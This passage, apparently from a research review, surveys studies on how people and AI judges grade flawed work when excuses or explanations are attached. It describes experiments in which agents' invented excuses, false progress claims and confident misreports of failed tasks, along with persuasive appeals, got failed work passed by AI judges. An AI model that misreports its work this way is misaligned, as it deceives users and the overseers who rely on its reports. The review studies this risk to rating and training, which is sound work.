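The studies so far show which reasons people prefer when they take them in, but persuasion researchers have also studied how closely people attend to reasons. According to the elaboration likelihood model, which the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed in the 1980s, people weigh a message's arguments when they are both motivated and able to think about it. Otherwise, they rely more on cues, such as how expert the speaker seems or how many arguments there are. Motivation depends largely on whether the matter affects them, and ability depends on time, knowledge and freedom from distraction. Most cases fall between weighing the arguments fully and relying only on cues.

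The model predicts that a careful reader of an excuse will consider whether the test is really unreliable, while a hurried reader may notice only that a reason was given. A weak excuse should therefore work better on the hurried reader.

The best-known experiment on empty reasons comes from *The mindlessness of ostensibly thoughtful action* (Chanowitz, Langer and Blank, 1978), which argued that people often respond to the familiar form of a request without attending to its meaning, unless complying takes effort or the form is unusual. The linguist Mark Liberman describes the procedure in *Generalization and truth*, a 2009 Language Log post. The researchers approached 120 adults who were about to use a copying machine at the City University of New York and asked to go first to copy either 5 or 20 pages. Some people heard only the request, while others also heard a real reason ("because I'm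 in a rush") or an empty one ("because I have to make copies"). The favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages than the person at the machine, and as large if the experimenter had more.

| Wording | Agreed, small favour | Agreed, large favour | Agreed, overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reason | 60% | 24% | 37.5% |
| Empty reason | 93% | 24% | 50% |
| Real reason | 94% | 42% | 62.5% |

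For small favours, an empty reason worked as well as a real one. That result became famous, and The Next Web (2015) was still retelling it almost forty years later. For large favours, an empty reason worked no better than none. The researchers had predicted this, since people who stood to lose more time had more cause to listen.

In the copier study, people turned down requests with an empty reason half the time overall, and 76% of the time when the favour was large. This part of the result is often forgotten. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, whom Liberman quotes, wrote in 2003 that people at the copier accepted almost any statement in the form of an explanation.

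Even the first half is shaky, because only 15 or 16 people heard each wording with a small favour. An empty reason raised agreement by 33 percentage points over no reason, but the standard error is about 14 points, so the true effect could be far smaller. The evidence that the effect disappears for large favours is weaker still. The effect was 33 points smaller for them, with a standard error of about 19 points. Across all favours, the empty reason raised agreement by 12.5 points, with a standard error of about 11. One of the two experimenters also knew the hypotheses, and the request without a reason was shorter than the others. Liberman adds that some people may have granted a small favour out of pity or bemusement at the reason.

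A partial replication did not support the original result. In *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984), Folkes reported three more studies at copying machines, with 82, 42 and 96 people. In the first, people were less likely to agree when the reason was controllable ("because I don't want to wait") than when it was uncontrollable ("because I feel really sick"). In the other two, people also agreed less often when given controllable reasons than when given the 1978 wordings. These differences should not have appeared if people responded only to the word "because". In a fourth study, 69 undergraduates received instructions meant to make them think harder about the requests, and their pattern of agreement suggested careful processing. Folkes concluded that people pay attention to the content of a reason.

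Folkes did not repeat the original conditions exactly, and the 1978 researchers replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not. That position is reasonable, but it is hard to refute and much weaker than the popular claim that any reason will do. Overall, the copier studies better support Weiner's view that the content of a reason matters. They also concern reasons given in advance for a favour, not excuses for something that has already gone wrong.

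There is other evidence that people can be satisfied by content that explains nothing. Weisberg and colleagues found in 2008 that people were more satisfied with explanations of psychological phenomena that contained neuroscience, even when the neuroscience was irrelevant to the logic. A 2016 paper by Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor, quoted on Language Log, lists several replications. A false excuse full of technical detail about time zones is more like the irrelevant neuroscience than like "because I have to make copies", since both the excuse and the neuroscience sound informative.

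### From colleagues to paid raters

The most important difference is what people are judging. Participants in these studies mostly judged how fair, likeable or dependable a person was, or whether to help or hire them, whereas a rater judges an answer. An excuse can clear the assistant of all blame and still leave the function broken, so a rater could accept the excuse and give the same low score. A justification such as "that case will never come up in practice" is a claim about the work itself, so justifications might do better than excuses with raters, even though they do worse between people.

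Raters have also suffered no harm, so they have no anger for an excuse to calm, and they will never have to maintain the program. Since Shaw and colleagues found that explanations help most after bad outcomes and where something is at stake, one would expect a smaller effect on raters, though not necessarily zero. Mroz and Allen's online participants had not lost any time to the latecomer either, and the excuse still helped. They earned $0.70 to watch a stranger in a short video and score her on five-point scales, which is about as close to a rating task as this research gets. However, the instructions asked them to imagine being at the meeting.

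Each of those participants saw one latecomer, while a rater may read dozens of answers in a day. The tenth claim that a test is unreliable will probably sound worse than the first. However, a rater who does not know which model wrote an answer cannot hold that model's record against it, and in the video study the record mattered more than the excuse.

Silence can hide a broken function from a rater, whereas everyone in the meeting could see that the woman was late. The advantage of an excuse over silence should therefore carry over only when the rater can see the fault.

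Lack of time is the best reason to expect raters to accept weak excuses. Someone with a minute to choose between two answers has limited ability to check them and little personal stake in the result, and the elaboration likelihood model predicts that people rely on cues under these conditions. In the copier study, agreeing to a large favour took time, which gave people a reason to think before saying yes. For a rater, by contrast, believing the note takes no effort, while doubting it means opening the test and running it again. Folkes's results suggest that even a hurried rater would distinguish "the package server was down" from "I did not bother to run the tests", but the rater may never check whether the server really was down.

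## How people rate a machine's mistake when an explanation comes with it

Other experiments test how people respond when a chatbot, a robot or an app gives reasons for what it did. In some, participants know the machine made a mistake and judge its next message. In others, they have to decide whether to believe an answer that may be wrong. A rater can be in either position. In the failing-test example, the rater's position depends on whether the screen shows the test run.

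### When the mistake is in plain view

*Who's Sorry Now*, a study of chatbot apologies, resembles an ordinary rating task because participants repeatedly chose the better of two replies. The researchers recruited 195 people through Prolific, a website for paid online studies, and analysed the choices of 162 after removing a pilot group and people who failed attention checks or gave poor responses. Participants read short conversations in which a chatbot made a mistake and a fictional user called Alice objected, then picked one of two replies from the chatbot. Both replies corrected the mistake in the same words and differed only in the apology.

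The chatbot made three mistakes. It suggested nursing or teaching to Alice, who had said she liked problem solving and teamwork. She asked whether it would have told a boy the same. It also cited an article that does not exist and gave a reservation time that seemed to be in the wrong time zone.

The apologies also came in three types. A rote apology consisted only of "I'm sorry". An empathic apology described the trouble the mistake might cause. An explanatory apology gave a cause: the chatbot had not accounted for the time difference, had picked up stereotypes from its training data, or had produced the citation from patterns in that data without checking it.

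The participants made 1,326 choices. Because the researchers tested three comparisons for each mistake, they counted a difference as significant only if its p-value was below 0.0167, a third of the usual threshold.

| Mistake | Choices | Order of preference | Significant differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three together | 1,326 | Explanatory, empathic, rote | All |
| Wrong reservation time | 438 | Explanatory, empathic, rote | All |
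| Biased career advice | 446 | Empathic, explanatory, rote | Empathic over each of the others |
| Invented citation | 442 | Explanatory, empathic, rote | None |

For the invented citation, the explanatory apology's advantage over the rote one came closest to statistical significance (p = 0.04). For the biased advice, the explanatory apology was not clearly better than a bare "I'm sorry".

Participants showed the clearest preference for "I didn't account for the time zone difference," in which the chatbot admits its own oversight and explains what caused the mistake. The explanations that mentioned training data did less well, and some participants took the one about stereotypes as an attempt to shift the blame. This is consistent with the idea that people want to know what went wrong but dislike hearing that something else was responsible. However, the explanations accompanied different mistakes,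 so the study cannot show whether the explanation or the mistake made the difference. People may want more sympathy after a sexist remark than after a mix-up about time zones.

Participants also gave reasons for their choices. They said they appreciated the explanation in 50.66% of the cases where they chose an explanatory apology, and complained of excuses or shifted blame in 12.39% of the cases where they rejected one. These percentages have different bases, so they can't be compared directly. Based on the published figures, participants chose an explanatory apology about 533 times and rejected one about 355 times. That makes roughly 270 favourable comments and 44 complaints, or 30% and 5% of the 888 or so comparisons that included an explanatory apology. The complaints are probably an undercount, because most participants explained what they liked about their choice, not what they disliked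 about the alternative.

People who rejected explanatory apologies most often complained that they contained unnecessary information (18.59% of rejections). Brevity was also the main reason people gave for choosing the rote apology, mentioned in 61.39% of those choices.

Some participants made excuses for the chatbot. When asked how they would react to it getting the reservation time wrong, 11.79% attributed the error to the user, for instance to unclear input, and 10.77% to a lack of necessary or current information. A reply that blamed the user's wording would have agreed with what the first group already believed.

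Every apology in the study came with a successful correction, and the conversation always ended with Alice thanking the chatbot. The choices therefore show which apology people prefer once the mistake has been fixed. A rater might be much less patient with the reasons given by a coding assistant that blames a test and leaves the function broken. The study also had no reply without an apology, so it cannot show whether people would prefer an explanation to no apology at all.

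### Blaming itself or something else

In *Who's Sorry Now*, the apologies differed in several ways at once. In *How should intelligent agents apologize to restore trust?* (Kim and Song, 2021), they differed only in whether the agent attributed its error to an internal or an external cause. The study tested 193 people in a stock-market scenario with 40 investment choices, using either a human-like or a machine-like agent. Blaming an internal cause repaired trust better when the agent was human-like, while blaming an external cause worked better when it was machine-like.

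Kim and Song started from two theories that seem to conflict. One holds that people treat computers as social actors and apply the usual social rules to them, which would favour admitting fault. The other is automation bias, the tendency to defer too readily to automated systems. Someone who expects a machine to be accurate would presumably be quick to believe that something else was at fault. The results suggest that both theories can be right, depending on how human the agent seems.

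It is unclear which half of this result applies to a language model. Participants in *Who's Sorry Now* gave chatbots an average rating of only 2.39 on a seven-point scale for human-like qualities such as intentions and consciousness. That suggests a chatbot should count as machine-like, so blaming a test or a server should work. But chatbots write fluent first-person prose and apologise readily, which could make them seem human-like. Raters who read model output all day may also see chatbots differently from people who use them occasionally.

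Research on robots mostly favours accepting blame. *Who's Sorry Now* cites a 2018 experiment by Correia and colleagues, in which a robot that attributed its failure to one of its own modules kept people's trust better than one that shifted the blame. It also cites findings that people rated agents as more intelligent and likeable when the agents took full blame and expressed empathy, and that robots seemed more capable when they added a plan for fixing the error. An honest error report that lists what still needs doing is similar to adding such a plan.

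These results agree with the 2006 accountant experiment, in which accepting blame worked better after failures of competence. Both concern opinions of the speaker rather than of the work.

### When people have to find the mistake themselves

An explanation can do more damage when nobody has pointed out the mistake, because it may stop people from noticing the error. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested this with 308 people in the United States in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. Each participant answered eight hard factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, with help from a fictional model called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, half included a paragraph arguing that the answer was right, and half included links to three sources. Each participant saw all eight combinations of these features once.

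| | Right answer, unexplained | Right answer, explained | Wrong answer, unexplained | Wrong answer, explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with it (no sources) | 67.2% | 78.2% | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Agreed with it (with sources) | 73.4% | 79.9% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
| Rating of its justification, 1–7 (no sources) | 2.58 | 5.52 | 2.81 | 5.51 |
| Likely to ask a follow-up question (no sources) | 71.4% | 28.2% | 65.3% | 27.6% |

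Averaged over answers with and without sources, an explanation raised agreement by about 9 percentage points when Theta was right and by about 7 when it was wrong. For wrong answers without sources, the increase was only 4.6 points, with a standard error of about 3, so the effect on wrong answers is less certain than the table might suggest. It is clearer when answers with sources are included. Participants agreed with unexplained wrong answers more often than with unexplained right ones because the researchers deliberately picked questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong.

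The ratings may matter more than the agreement figures, since training uses ratings. Participants rated the quality of justifications almost equally for wrong answers (5.51) and right answers (5.52), though answers with no justification naturally scored low. An explanation also made participants much less likely to ask a follow-up question that might have revealed the error.

Participants spent about a minute on each question, much like the evaluators in *PERSONAJUDGE*, and an explanation did not significantly change that time. Many of them seem to have read the explanation and moved on without checking it.

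Links to sources reduced agreement with wrong answers from 78.2% to 68.2% when there was no explanation. When the wrong answer had both links and an explanation, agreement was back up to 76.9%. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link, and participants opened one in only about a quarter of the cases where they could. When they did, they answered correctly 37.0% of the time despite Theta's wrong answer, compared with 24.2% when they did not, and they took about twice as long. People who open links may be more careful to begin with, so the links may explain only part of the difference. A rater who has a log of the failed test but little time is in a similar position, and these figures suggest that many raters would not open the log.

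### Wrong verdicts on news headlines

Explanations also made an AI system's false verdicts on news headlines more convincing. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (2025), Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues asked 589 people to rate 20 headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, participants saw the AI system's verdict on the headline and could revise their answer. About half of the verdicts were wrong. According to a preprint of the study, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), 289 people saw only the verdicts, and 300 also saw explanations written by GPT-3, an early language model.

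The average ratings after the verdict, calculated from the study's regression results, were as follows:

| Headline | AI verdict | Verdict only | Verdict with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | False (correct) | 1.68 | 1.61 |
| False | True (wrong) | 2.39 | 2.64 |
| True | True (correct) | 3.62 | 3.77 |
| True | False (wrong) | 2.61 | 2.36 |

Adding an explanation moved belief 0.25 points towards a wrong verdict, but only 0.07 to 0.15 points towards a correct one. The verdict itself had a much larger effect. Without an explanation, belief was further from the truth after a wrong verdict than after a correct one, by 0.71 points for false headlines and 1.01 points for true ones.

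A correct verdict often confirms what someone already thinks, so an explanation has less opportunity to change their mind than when the verdict is wrong. The finding is therefore not enough to conclude that people find lies more convincing than the truth. Danry and colleagues had also selected the most coherent of GPT-3's explanations, to test them at their best. The effect did not extend to trivia. When another 610 people rated statements such as "The black box in a plane is black", an explanation added nothing reliable to the effect of a wrong verdict. People may have firmer ideas about how to judge a trivia claim than a headline about a recent event, but the study did not test why the results differed.

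Participants who reported more knowledge of a headline's topic were somewhat more likely to believe a false headline after reading a deceptive explanation. Scores on a short test of reflective thinking made no detectable difference. Raters whom developers recruit for their self-described expertise may therefore still believe a plausible false excuse.

### Longer explanations and admissions of doubt

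Length alone can make an answer seem more reliable. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues asked 301 people to estimate how likely a model's answers were to be correct. Each person judged 40 answers to multiple-choice or trivia questions. For 122 participants, the answers came with the model's usual explanations. For the other 179, the researchers varied the explanation's length and how sure it sounded. Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34. The shortest replies gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure", with no reason.

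Participants' confidence rose with the length of the explanation, but they did not get better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues measured this with the AUC, which here is the probability that a person rates a randomly chosen right answer as more likely to be correct than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Participants averaged 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no reasons. If the extra words had raised confidence only in right answers, the AUC would have gone up. Confidence in wrong answers therefore almost certainly rose too, although the researchers did not report it separately.

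The wording also strongly affected participants' confidence in the answers, which was lowest when an answer began "I am not sure", higher with "I am somewhat sure", and highest with "I am sure". The researchers had told the model which phrase to use, so the phrase did not necessarily match the model's chances of being right. When they later looked only at cases where the phrase matched the model's internal confidence, participants judged the answers more accurately.

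An admission of doubt can therefore help a user, but only if the doubt is justified, and a person reading a single answer cannot tell whether it is. A developer who rewarded answers only for inspiring confidence would end up favouring "I am sure" whether or not the model was right. Such rewards could also discourage honest error reports, because these give readers a reason to be less confident.

### Whether the content matters

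*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019), a small study, suggested that an explanation might not need any content. It adapted the copying-machine experiment to a mock nutrition app. Thirty people, all with a background in computing, used the app to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight. Ten saw no explanations, ten saw real ones, and ten saw empty ones such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm."

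Participants reported similar trust in the app whether its explanation was empty or real, and usually less trust when it gave none. The app recommended a salad for lunch, although the mother liked salad least and wanted something else if it would not affect the result too much. Four people in each group that received an explanation chose the salad, and nobody in the group without one did.

Eiband and colleagues had only ten people per group, so they reported their results without significance tests. The difference between none and four out of ten could easily be due to chance. The salad was also not clearly a mistake, because the mother had put her diet first. The study is best read as an early attempt to test whether the copying-machine result carries over to software. Later work gives reason to doubt that an explanation is enough regardless of what it says.

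Spillner, Ringe and colleagues found the opposite tendency in *My, my, how can I resist you?*. Their participants guessed whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Some received bogus explanations of the AI's prediction, which sounded plausible but didn't reflect how it was made. These participants were less likely to follow the AI than those who received no explanation, and participants generally tended towards their own intuitions. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues used an image-classification task in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (2019) and found that weak explanations led people to underestimate a system's accuracy.

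The two large experiments on hidden mistakes also show that people pay some attention to the content of explanations. Three of Kim and colleagues' twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. The one about Brazil stated that the country had 213 million of the continent's 430 million people, about half, but also that it had more than two thirds. Participants agreed with the contradictory answers 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for wrong answers with a consistent explanation and about 73% for wrong answers with none. The contradictions all came from three questions, which may have been easier in other ways, but 19 participants mentioned contradictions when asked why they had disagreed with Theta.

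Danry and colleagues found something similar with faulty logic. A deceptive explanation could be factually plausible but fail to support the verdict. When it failed, belief in false headlines was 0.35 points lower than when the explanation supported the verdict. That difference is larger than the 0.25 points that an explanation added to belief on average.

People can therefore catch an explanation that is inconsistent or irrelevant. But a false excuse like "This test compares local time with UTC, so it fails after midnight" is consistent and would explain the failure if it were true.

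### Is it reasonable to prefer explained answers?

People have good reasons to prefer an explained answer. Explanations usually contain information that lets the reader follow the reasoning, notice a contradiction and use the answer more easily. A person who cannot check an answer directly may reasonably treat a good explanation as a sign that whoever produced it knew the subject.

The results from Kim and colleagues partly support this defence. In their experiment, explanations raised agreement with right answers by an average of 8.75 points and with wrong answers by 6.65. If the same averages held for a model that is right 90% of the time, explaining every answer would raise the share of questions that people get right by about 7 points (0.9 × 8.75 − 0.1 × 6.65 ≈ 7.2). The benefit would disappear only if the model were wrong more than about 57% of the time. These figures come from a dozen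 deliberately hard questions, so the exact numbers mean little, but people who rely on a mostly accurate model are probably better off with explanations.

The habit of treating an explanation as a sign of better work is useful in general, but it misleads raters when both answers in a preference pair contain the same flaw. A rater who relies on it without knowing that the answers are equally flawed will choose the explained one. Each choice may be reasonable given what the rater knows, but the resulting data will favour explanations of flawed work.

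The defence also depends on good explanations and good answers going together, and training could weaken that connection. Kim and colleagues suspect that models explain their answers by default because people prefer longer responses. If a model gives a fluent explanation with every answer, raters can't use the presence of one to tell a careful answer from a careless one. They would have to check whether the explanation is true, which takes longer.

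### The missing comparison

None of the studies described here had raters choose between two copies of the same flawed output, one with a false excuse and one without. Kim and colleagues came closest by showing the same wrong answer with and without an explanation, but each participant saw only one version, and the explanation argued that the answer was right. *Who's Sorry Now* used paired choices, but both replies had already fixed the mistake. Wen and colleagues had people judge flawed programs, but did not vary only the explanation for the same program. Zhang and Kyong Lee (2025) compared four responses to robot failures: an apology citing an internal cause, an apology citing an external cause, a denial and no response. However, they measured how well each repaired trust, not how people rated the robot's work.

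In the experiments on hidden mistakes, Theta's explanations gave no hint that anything was wrong. The results are therefore a fair guide to how raters would respond when a coding assistant describes its broken repair as complete and gives plausible reasons why it works. They are a weaker guide to how raters would respond to excuses, because an excuse reveals a failure that the rater might otherwise have missed.

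## How AI judges grade failed work that comes with an explanation

Researchers can have an AI judge grade the same failed work repeatedly with different text attached. This is hard to do with people, who remember what they have seen. Four studies have used this method to measure how the text alone affects the grade, covering answers about images, records of web browsing, mathematics solutions and replies to unsafe requests. Only the web browsing study tested invented excuses, but the others help show which kinds of remarks sway a judge.

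### Explanations for wrong answers

In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how 14 judges released in 2025 and 2026 graded answers to questions about images. The images included charts, medical images and pictures that often lead models to report things that are not there. GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, had answered 180 questions, 96 of them wrongly. Each judge saw the image, the question and the model's answer, but not the correct answer, and chose one of four verdicts from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct". The researchers counted both "incorrect" verdicts as rejections.

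The judges also graded the same answers with a text attached. GPT-5.4 mini wrote plain explanations of 80 to 100 words on why its answer was right, and was told not to invent visual details. The researchers also tried the reasoning the model had produced with each answer, and had the model rewrite that reasoning using 41 persuasion techniques, including compliments and threats. Two control texts gave no support for the answer. One was filler, with phrases such as "After carefully examining the image and considering all relevant factors", and the other was reasoning about a different question.

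The average rejection rates were as follows:

| Text attached | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain explanation | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Original reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Persuasive rewriting | 29.9% | 12.6% |
| Empty text | 45.5% | 25.1% |
| Reasoning about another question | 74.5% | 54.0% |

AI judges rejected wrong answers less often when the answers came with an explanation. The rejection rate fell by 12.7 percentage points with a plain explanation and by 12.5 with deliberate persuasion, so persuasion techniques such as compliments and threats added nothing on average. Three AI models rated how much rhetoric each technique produced, and their ratings did not correlate with the technique's effect.

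Judges rejected slightly more wrong answers with the empty text than without it. Unlike the people at the copying machine who gave way to "because I have to make copies", they responded to content that supported the particular answer, even when the image contradicted it.

Even after calling a wrong answer "definitely incorrect", a judge accepted it 36 to 39% of the time when a supporting text came with it. With the empty text, the judge accepted the answer 10% of the time, which gives a rough idea of how often verdicts change for other reasons.

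These questions were difficult, and the judges answered only 52.1% of them correctly on their own. A judge that cannot work out the answer is likely to rely on the explanation, so Cai and colleagues added 70 easy questions with deliberately wrong answers. The judges could answer 93.2% of these themselves, but persuasive explanations still lowered the rate at which they rejected the wrong answers from about 84% to 77%. That drop is roughly half the one on the harder questions, so not knowing the answer explains only part of the effect.

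The size of the effect also depended on the layout. In most of the tests, the judge received the answer and the explanation as separate items. When the researchers merged them into a single reply for six of the judges, explanations raised the average rating of wrong answers by 20 to 23 points on a 100-point scale, compared with about 14 points in the usual layout. A coding assistant's work and remarks often reach a judge in a single reply, so the separate layout may understate the effect in practice.

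Two judges did not become more lenient. Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected 61.5% of wrong answers without an explanation and 67.7% with a plain one. Its threshold for accepting an answer moved by almost the same small amount when the text was empty, so the explanations' claims seem to have had little effect. GPT-5.6 Luna became more accurate, rejecting more wrong answers (38.5%, up from 28.1%) and fewer right ones (16.7%, down from 22.6%). But empty text also improved its judgement, so useful information in the explanations can't be the whole reason. On a separate set of everyday photographs, explanations made GPT-5.6 Luna more lenient.

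When wrong answers came with a supporting text, the rejection rate fell by 4 to 13 percentage points for the other four commercial judges and by about 20 points for the eight open-weight judges. Cai and colleagues ran every commercial judge with as little reasoning as its settings allowed, so a developer who pays for longer reasoning might get better verdicts.

### Leniency and discernment

Explanations made judges accept more right answers as well as more wrong ones, so the overall share of correct verdicts fell only slightly, from 58.3% to between 56.4% and 56.7%. A developer who tracked only that figure could easily have missed the effect of the explanations.

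Signal detection theory separates a judge's leniency from its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. It assumes that each answer seems correct to the judge to some degree, and that the judge accepts any answer above a threshold. Right answers tend to seem more correct than wrong ones, but the two groups overlap. Discriminability (d′) measures how far apart the groups are. The criterion (c) measures how strict the threshold is, and a judge with a lower c accepts more answers, both right and wrong.

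Both come from the two rejection rates. The function z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 16% becomes about −1. Discriminability is z for wrong answers minus z for right answers, and the criterion is the average of the two. Using the average rates for no explanation and for a plain explanation gives:

| | No explanation | Plain explanation |
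|---|---|---|
| z for wrong answers rejected | −0.192 (42.4%) | −0.533 (29.7%) |
| z for right answers rejected | −0.729 (23.3%) | −1.146 (12.6%) |
| Discriminability, d′ | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| Criterion, c | −0.46 | −0.84 |

The criterion fell sharply, while discriminability hardly changed and if anything rose. Cai and colleagues repeated the calculation for each judge separately and averaged the results. The criterion fell by 0.39 (95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.50), and discriminability rose by 0.04 (95% confidence interval −0.16 to 0.26). The explanations clearly made the judges more lenient, but the results don't show whether the judges also became slightly better or worse at telling right from wrong.

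A judge like this still favors correct answers. Without explanations, it accepts 76.7% of correct answers and 57.6% of wrong ones, a gap of about 19 percentage points. Adding a plain explanation to wrong answers raises their acceptance rate by 12.7 points, about two thirds of that gap, and is usually far easier than finding the correct answer.

### Blaming the website

None of those explanations was meant to admit a failure. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) is closer to the failing-test example because it includes invented excuses for an agent's conduct. The researchers collected 800 records of AI agents attempting website tasks, such as booking a hotel or finding a product. Each record contained screenshots, the agent's actions and the thoughts it had written at each step. Claude Sonnet 4 then rewrote the thoughts in the failed runs but left the actions and screenshots unchanged. Nine judges, released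 between 2024 and 2025, decided whether the agent had completed its task.

In the "environment blaming" condition, the rewritten thoughts attributed the agent's hesitations and odd actions to slow pages, confusing layouts and similar problems, which the researchers allowed to be made up. In Scott and Lyman's terms, these explanations are mostly appeals to accident.

The excuses raised the false positive rate (the share of failed runs that a judge passed) by 7.8 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 for o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. The published rates imply that 360 of the 800 runs had failed. Claude Sonnet 4 passed 56 of these with the original thoughts and about 84 with the excuses. For o4-mini, the number more than doubled, from 23 to about 50. Both judges could see from the actions and screenshots that the runs had failed, and both had been fairly strict with the original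 thoughts.

In one failed run, the agent used an online catalogue of plasmids, which are small loops of DNA used in laboratories. It had to list every plasmid of a certain type with its main features, but it stopped after looking at only four of about eight to ten. Its original thoughts recorded several clicks as failed, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged the run a failure because the list was incomplete. In the rewritten thoughts, the agent blamed invented obstacles, including shifting layouts and unresponsive tables. Claude Sonnet 4 then passed the run with the same four entries and praised the agent for overcoming "technical challenges with the dynamic interface".

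In another run, the agent had to name a hotel in Phuket with a kids' club and list its family-friendly features. It failed to log in to a travel company's site, filled in a contact form and stopped. The rewritten thoughts kept the login failure but changed its suggested cause from wrong credentials to a temporary fault in the site. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the original run a failure. It judged the rewritten version a success, calling the contact form a "reasonable and effective alternative" while acknowledging that the agent had not directly identified a hotel.

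Gemini 2.5 Flash, the judge, correctly reported that there was no hotel, but it lowered the standard for success. It used an excuse from the agent's thoughts to justify treating an inquiry as good enough, given the site's limits. The Qwen Team's evaluator did something similar when it dismissed failing tests.

Invented progress can also mislead judges by giving them false information. In one run, the agent had to book a stay from 30 March but clicked on 31 March. The rewritten thoughts included the false claim that it had selected 30 March, and Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted this, although the record of the click was unchanged.

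Averaged over the nine judges, invented progress raised the false positive rate more than any other kind of rewriting. GPT-4o's rate rose by 27.3 points, from 29% to over 56%, but the rates for Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini rose by only about 7.5 points, roughly as much as from blaming the website. A judge can catch a false claim about a date by checking the screenshots, but checking helps less against an excuse. A screenshot rarely shows whether a page was slow, and confirming that an obstacle was real would not show that the agent finished the task.

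The experiment does not completely isolate the effect of the excuses. In the plasmid run, the rewriting added excuses but also removed honest notes that clicks had failed, so the increase in false positives may come partly from the missing notes. This hardly matters for training, since a model that replaces honest notes with excuses would get the combined benefit.

The rewriting could also have swayed the judges by making the thoughts more polished. Making them sound more confident, without adding false claims, raised false positive rates by 5 to 10 points, about as much as the excuses did for Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini. Making them sound careful and methodical had a relatively small effect, so not every rewriting by a capable model sways a judge, though a neutral rewriting would have been a better control.

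The researchers also ran an experiment in which the agents wrote their own accounts. They gave the same 50 tasks to two otherwise identical agents, telling one to report problems plainly and the other to sound confident and treat any problem as minor, much like a justification by denial of injury. Both completed nearly the same share of tasks. GPT-4o overestimated the confident agent's success rate by 22.9 points, and GLM-4.1V, an open-weight judge, by 19.6 points. The instructions could have changed what the agents did as well as what they wrote, and 50 tasks is a small sample. Still, the agents wrote these accounts during the task, and nobody edited them afterward.

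### Appeals to a mathematics grader

Excuses can also be pleas for leniency. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared one such plea with six other appeals. GPT-4o wrote solutions with deliberate errors to problems from six sets, ranging from primary-school arithmetic to university mathematics. The researchers attached short appeals to these solutions and had AI judges score the solutions from 0 to 5. The appeals didn't change the mathematics, so a fair grader would have ignored them.

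The study tested 14 judges from model families released between 2023 and 2025. The table covers four of them: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and two sizes of Qwen 2.5. Four judges and six problem sets give 24 cases for each appeal. The average changes are calculated from the published results and include cases where the score fell.

| Appeal | What it claims | Cases in which the score rose | Average change |
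|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocity | My effort deserves credit | 23 of 24 | +2.2% |
| Consistency | You have approved this method before | 22 of 24 | +3.2% |
| Identity | A logical model like you will agree | 20 of 24 | +1.8% |
| Authority | An expert has checked this | 18 of 24 | +1.5% |
| Flattery | You are expert enough to see that this works | 16 of 24 | +0.4% |
| Majority | Most people agree with this | 11 of 24 | −0.7% |
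| Hardship | This has limitations, but I worked under difficult conditions | 7 of 24 | −1.0% |

The hardship plea lowered the score in 17 cases and raised it in seven. Five of the increases came from one judge, the smaller Qwen model, while the larger Qwen model gave lower scores on all six problem sets. Hwang and colleagues report an average gain of 0.89% for this plea, but that average includes only the cases in which it raised the score.

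Most of the effects were small. The largest in the table was for GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose average score on one set of problems rose from 3.88 to 4.19 when the appeal mentioned its past assessments. Combining two appeals could raise scores more, by up to 10.6% for the smaller Qwen model.

Hwang and colleagues also had that model choose between two solutions to each of 100 problems, which is closer to how developers build preference pairs. Adding the appeal to consistency to a solution raised its share of wins from 36% to 42%. Adding the hardship plea left its share almost unchanged (35.5%), but the competing solution's share rose from 41% to 45%. With only 100 problems, a four-point change could easily be chance, although it is in the same direction as most of the scores.

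The plea for credit and the plea of hardship both mention effort, but judges nearly always raised the score for the first and usually lowered it for the second. In the published examples, the plea for credit includes a claim that the solution follows "proper reasoning and structure", while the plea of hardship includes an admission that it "may have certain limitations". The admission is the most obvious reason for the difference in scores, but the two pleas also differ in tone, and nobody tested the admission without the hardship.

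### An apology before unsafe text

Adding an apology to a reply made AI judges more likely to favour it in *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025). The researchers asked 11 judges, mostly models from 2024, which of two replies was safer. The prompts covered subjects such as self-harm and misinformation. In one condition, they put the sentence "I'm sorry, as a chatbot I cannot respond to this" in front of a reply and left the rest unchanged. One such reply apologised and then provided the requested tweets claiming that chemtrails are real.

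When the judges compared a reply with a copy of itself that began with the apology, the correct verdict was a tie, but nine of the 11 judges preferred the copy. Their net preference, the share of verdicts for the copy minus the share for the original, ranged from 39 to 97 percentage points and was highest for GPT-4 Turbo. Command R Plus almost always called a tie, while the smaller Command R favoured the original by 49 points.

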